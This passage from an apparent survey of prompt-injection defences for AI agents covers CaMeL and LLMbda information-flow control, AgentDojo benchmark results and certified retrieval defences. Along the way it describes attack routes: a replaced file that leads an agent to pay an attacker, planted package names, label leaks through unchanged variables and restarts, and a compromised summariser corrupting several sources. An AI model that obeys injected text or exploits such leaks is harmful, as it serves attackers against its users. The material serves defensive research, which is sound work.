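Information-flow control is an alternative to counting sources: software tracks where each value came from and restricts what it may affect. CaMeL, a defence by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses it with two models. One writes a program from the user's request and never reads outside text. The other reads outside text but can only return values to the program. The software labels each value with its origin and checks the labels before every tool call.

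Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, developed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved a property called noninterference for every program written in it. If two runs differ only in their untrusted text, they give the same results wherever the label is "trusted", with one exception. Untrusted text may affect whether the program finishes, for instance by triggering a check that blocks it. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of a trusted result q in the two runs, and let u and v be the probabilities that the runs don't finish. Then

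½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (u + v)/2

If one run fails to finish 10% of the time and the other 20%, the trusted results can differ by at most 15 percentage points. If both runs always finish, the trusted results don't differ at all. Garby and colleagues checked the proof by computer, and it applies to the software that runs the agents as well as to the language as defined on paper.

CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found ways for information to leak despite its labels. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a program changes it because of a secret, but not when the program leaves it unchanged for the same reason, even though an attacker can learn just as much from the unchanged variable. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from outside the labelled part of the software, so an attacker could learn another bit of a secret from each restart.

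None of this shows whether an untrusted value is true. If a policy allows the coder to install a package only when its name comes from a trusted source, it blocks the planted package, but also a genuine requirement that the web reader found in the documentation. LLMbda allows a program to endorse a value, which relabels it as trusted, but endorsing package names from the page allows both packages. The label can't distinguish between them, though a vote among independent sources could in principle.

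Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests tool-using agents against injected instructions. They also reran CaMeL, with and without its policy checks. They used 16 tasks with nine attacks each and repeated everything three times. The totals differ because some of the CaMeL runs didn't finish.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
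|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

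With Randori, no attacks succeeded against a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, so the total was two successes in 1,296 attacked runs. Both came from a case in which the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. The program had endorsed the file's contents, and the attack failed when endorsement was unavailable.

Most of the protection in these tests came from keeping the planning model away from outside text. CaMeL stopped over 99% of the attacks even without its policy checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that the program would never use. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of how much protection the labels add, and its attacks were not adaptive. The comparison also favours Randori, which enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse values. With 16 different tasks, each completion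 rate is uncertain by around 20 percentage points, which is enough to hide a considerable drop in task completion.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. An assistant that answers meeting requests is supposed to reveal the user's calendar to strangers, but noninterference for secrets forbids this. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that carries out the same plan and never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing that the imaginary agent couldn't also have revealed. Withdrawing every tool that an injection could use achieves this if it happens before the agent first reads outside text, and if each injection triggers only one call, whose timing doesn't depend on the secrets. As with Zha and Wang's rules against agent worms, an agent that has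 read an email then can't send a reply. Dongol's framework doesn't cover harmful actions that leak nothing, or multi-agent systems.

### Where the assumptions can fail

| Guarantee | Limit on the attacker | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Number of passages | Separate reading of each passage, and enough honest passages with the answer |
| SMSR | Number of signed false entries retrieved | A secret key, no way around the signing server, and a reliable judge |
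| Multi-source certifier | Number of control domains | Authentic origins, correct extraction, and a trusted list for values with one source |
| LLMbda | None on the amount of untrusted text | Correct labels, the right policy at every tool, and careful endorsement |

Sources can easily lose their isolation when agents pass on one another's work. If one summariser reads five independent pages and sends the coder five summaries, an attacker who controls the summariser can change all five. The pages then count as one source under Pandey and colleagues' definition. Separate summarisers would avoid this only if no single page could influence more than one of them.

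An authenticated record can still be false, as can a signed message between agents. Authentication also has to identify the organisation rather than the document. Pandey and colleagues found that when the certifier counted original documents instead of domains, one corrupted organisation with two documents could get a false value certified against a single honest source. Sharma leaves the signing of messages between agents for later work.

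The extractor is the model that reads values from the documents. If the same extractor reads every document, one systematic mistake can produce several matching errors, which the certifier would count as independent votes. Pandey and colleagues checked 654 readings of honest documents for each of six set-ups and found no case in which two documents yielded the same wrong value. Some models converted a name from Cyrillic to Latin letters, and when they did so inconsistently, the certifier refused a legitimate payment.

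A policy can be wrong even when the software enforces it perfectly. If a developer forgets to require a trusted package name at the installation tool, noninterference still holds, but the coder can install the attacker's package. In Randori, the planning model decides what to endorse before it reads any outside text, so an injection can't influence that decision. But the model can still endorse too much, and the two successful attacks needed only one such endorsement.
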